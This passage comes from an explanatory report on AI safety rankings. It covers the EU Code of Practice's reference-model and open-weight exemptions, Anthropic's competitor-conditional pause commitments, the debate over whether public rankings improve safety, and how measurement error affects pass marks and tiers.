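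In a clearer case, the Future of Life Institute used one ranking to build another when it consulted Arena's leaderboard to decide which companies to grade. Leaderboards also have a small official role in Europe. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists setting up public leaderboards as one way a developer can monitor a model after release, but it does not ease any requirements for developers whose models rank high on one.

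### The EU's reference-model rule

Developers can sign the Code to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. A signatory has fewer duties for a "similarly safe or safer model", based on a comparison with one "safe reference model" instead of a whole field. The signatory has to make this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

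A reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, or it has been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The signatory knows enough about it. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models. For anyone else's, it does so only if the signatory has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
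- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference, for example in design or safeguards, could foreseeably increase the risk to a material extent.

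Lower scores are better under this rule because it treats less capable models as less dangerous. The condition covers every relevant benchmark, so it closely resembles dominance, but a new benchmark could still change the result.

A signatory whose model qualifies doesn't have to arrange independent outside evaluations of that risk, give outside evaluators free access after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates to that report. It still has to assess the risks itself, take safety measures, report serious incidents and justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do everything it had skipped.

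This is a better basis for an exemption than a rank, because a model can't qualify just by being safer than bad rivals. The Code also requires a safety margin for measurement error. But a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment under the Code. A signatory with several possible references could also choose the one with the highest benchmark scores. Those scores may be high partly by luck (the winner's curse again), which would make the limit too loose.

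Another exemption in the Code does depend on the pool. Signatories don't have to apply its security measures, which protect models from theft, to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This is presumably because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one anyone can download. But a single open-weight release can end this duty for every weaker closed model. The Code also doesn't explain how to compare models with different strengths. A model that is worse than an open one at most tasks but better at biology might still be worth stealing.

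### Pledges that depend on competitors

Some developers' safety promises also depend on how they compare with others. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it dropped this unconditional promise, arguing that if it slowed down while others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead.

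Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, contains three commitments that depend on competitors. "Highly capable" here means models that could replace all of the company's AI researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
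| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay until Anthropic's own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Whether the second commitment applies depends on the least careful competitor. Suppose Anthropic and three competitors all have highly capable models. Two of the competitors can show that the risk is contained, but the third can't. Neither commitment to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't alone in the lead and not all its competitors are safe. If the third competitor closed down, the second commitment would apply, even if Anthropic's own models hadn't changed. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack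 the information to tell which situation it is in.

These commitments are minimums, and Anthropic (2026) says it remains free to pause in any other circumstances. When a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks, the policy requires approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also requires the company to say when it thinks its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

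One executive defended the change, telling *TIME* that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Someone who had pushed for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

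Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called such changes a "moving goalpost". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause pledges, and that some of the companies' new conditions depended on competitors. No developer would have to pause first if they all made pausing conditional on the others.

The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen if one developer paused alone. If less careful developers took its place, an unconditional promise to pause could make things worse. If others followed, or if progress slowed, a conditional promise would give up that benefit. A safety ranking can't show which would happen, but conditional promises make it more important to know how developers' safeguards compare.

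### Does publishing an unstable ranking help?

Supporters of public rankings argue that competing for places makes companies disclose more and try harder. Their best evidence is the 2024 edition of the Transparency Index, for which companies disclosed much new information. But this is evidence only about openness, and fewer companies wrote reports for the next edition.

The evidence that rankings make companies safer is weaker. The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks, and that one of them, Meta, rose two places. But the institute also notes that legal deadlines in the United States and the EU were approaching, so the companies might have done the same without a ranking.

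Critics reply that rankings reward good presentation, which would help to explain why companies that wrote their own reports did better on the Transparency Index. The Future of Life Institute itself found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' conduct, and concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice. This is a concern for any index that relies mostly on company documents.

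A ranking also gives the leader little reason to keep a promise that its rivals are dropping. Anthropic weakened its pause pledge between the winter and summer editions of the Safety Index, yet its score fell by only 0.01 and it stayed first. The other companies in the top three had also weakened their pledges, and their scores fell slightly too.

Whether a ranking gives false assurance depends partly on what the evaluator publishes with it. eWeek's headline was that no company had done better than a C+, which is unlikely to make readers complacent. A list without grades would have shown only that Anthropic came first. Relying on a single measure can also give false assurance, as the veterans' hospitals showed.

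Supporters have their own reason to want stable rankings. Suppose two developers' models are equally safe, and each measured failure rate has a standard error of 0.5 points. If one developer then cuts its true failure rate by 0.2 points, its chance of ranking above the other rises only from 50% to 61%, so it gains little from the improvement. With 16 times as many tests, the chance would be about 87%.

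Neither side can cite a good test of how rankings affect safety. A researcher could compare developers before and after an index first covered them, using similar developers outside the index as a control group. But there are few large developers, and the indexes already cover most of them.

### Pass marks and tiers

An evaluator can avoid ranks by setting a pass mark or sorting developers into broad tiers. A new rival can't change whether others pass a fixed mark, and two developers well above it don't need to be ranked against each other. But results are still unstable for developers near a boundary.

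Suppose the limit is a true failure rate of 2%, and the standard error is again 0.5 points. The table shows a system's chance of passing under three rules. The first passes any system whose measured rate is below 2%. The second adds a safety margin, which lowers the cut-off to about 1.2%. The third uses four times as many tests, which halves the standard error, so a smaller margin is enough and the cut-off is about 1.6%.

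| True failure rate | No margin | Margin | Margin and four times the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 98% | 64% | 99% |
| 1.5% | 84% | 26% | 64% |
| 2.0% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 2.5% | 16% | under 1% | under 1% |

Without a margin, a system with a true failure rate of 2.5% passes about once in six attempts, so a developer that can keep retaking the test will eventually pass. The margin nearly prevents this, but it also makes about a third of systems with a true failure rate of 1% fail the test. Running more tests avoids most of those failures. For an exemption, where wrongly passing a system is worse than wrongly failing one, the margin is worth having even without the extra tests.

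Measurement error matters much less when the threshold applies to something a developer knows fairly accurately, such as the computing power used to train a model. The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act begin at 10²⁵ training operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But a developer can plan to stay just below that line, and computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

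Pass marks also give a developer no reason to improve once it has passed. Tiers give it another boundary to aim for, but with more boundaries, more developers score close to one, as with the Safety Index's letter grades. An evaluator can place boundaries in wide gaps, such as the one between Google DeepMind and Meta, but those gaps may close by the next edition.

Another option is to move a developer to a different tier only when its new score is clearly beyond the boundary. Under that rule, OpenAI would have kept its C+ when its score fell by 0.03. But two developers with the same score could then have different grades because one used to score higher.
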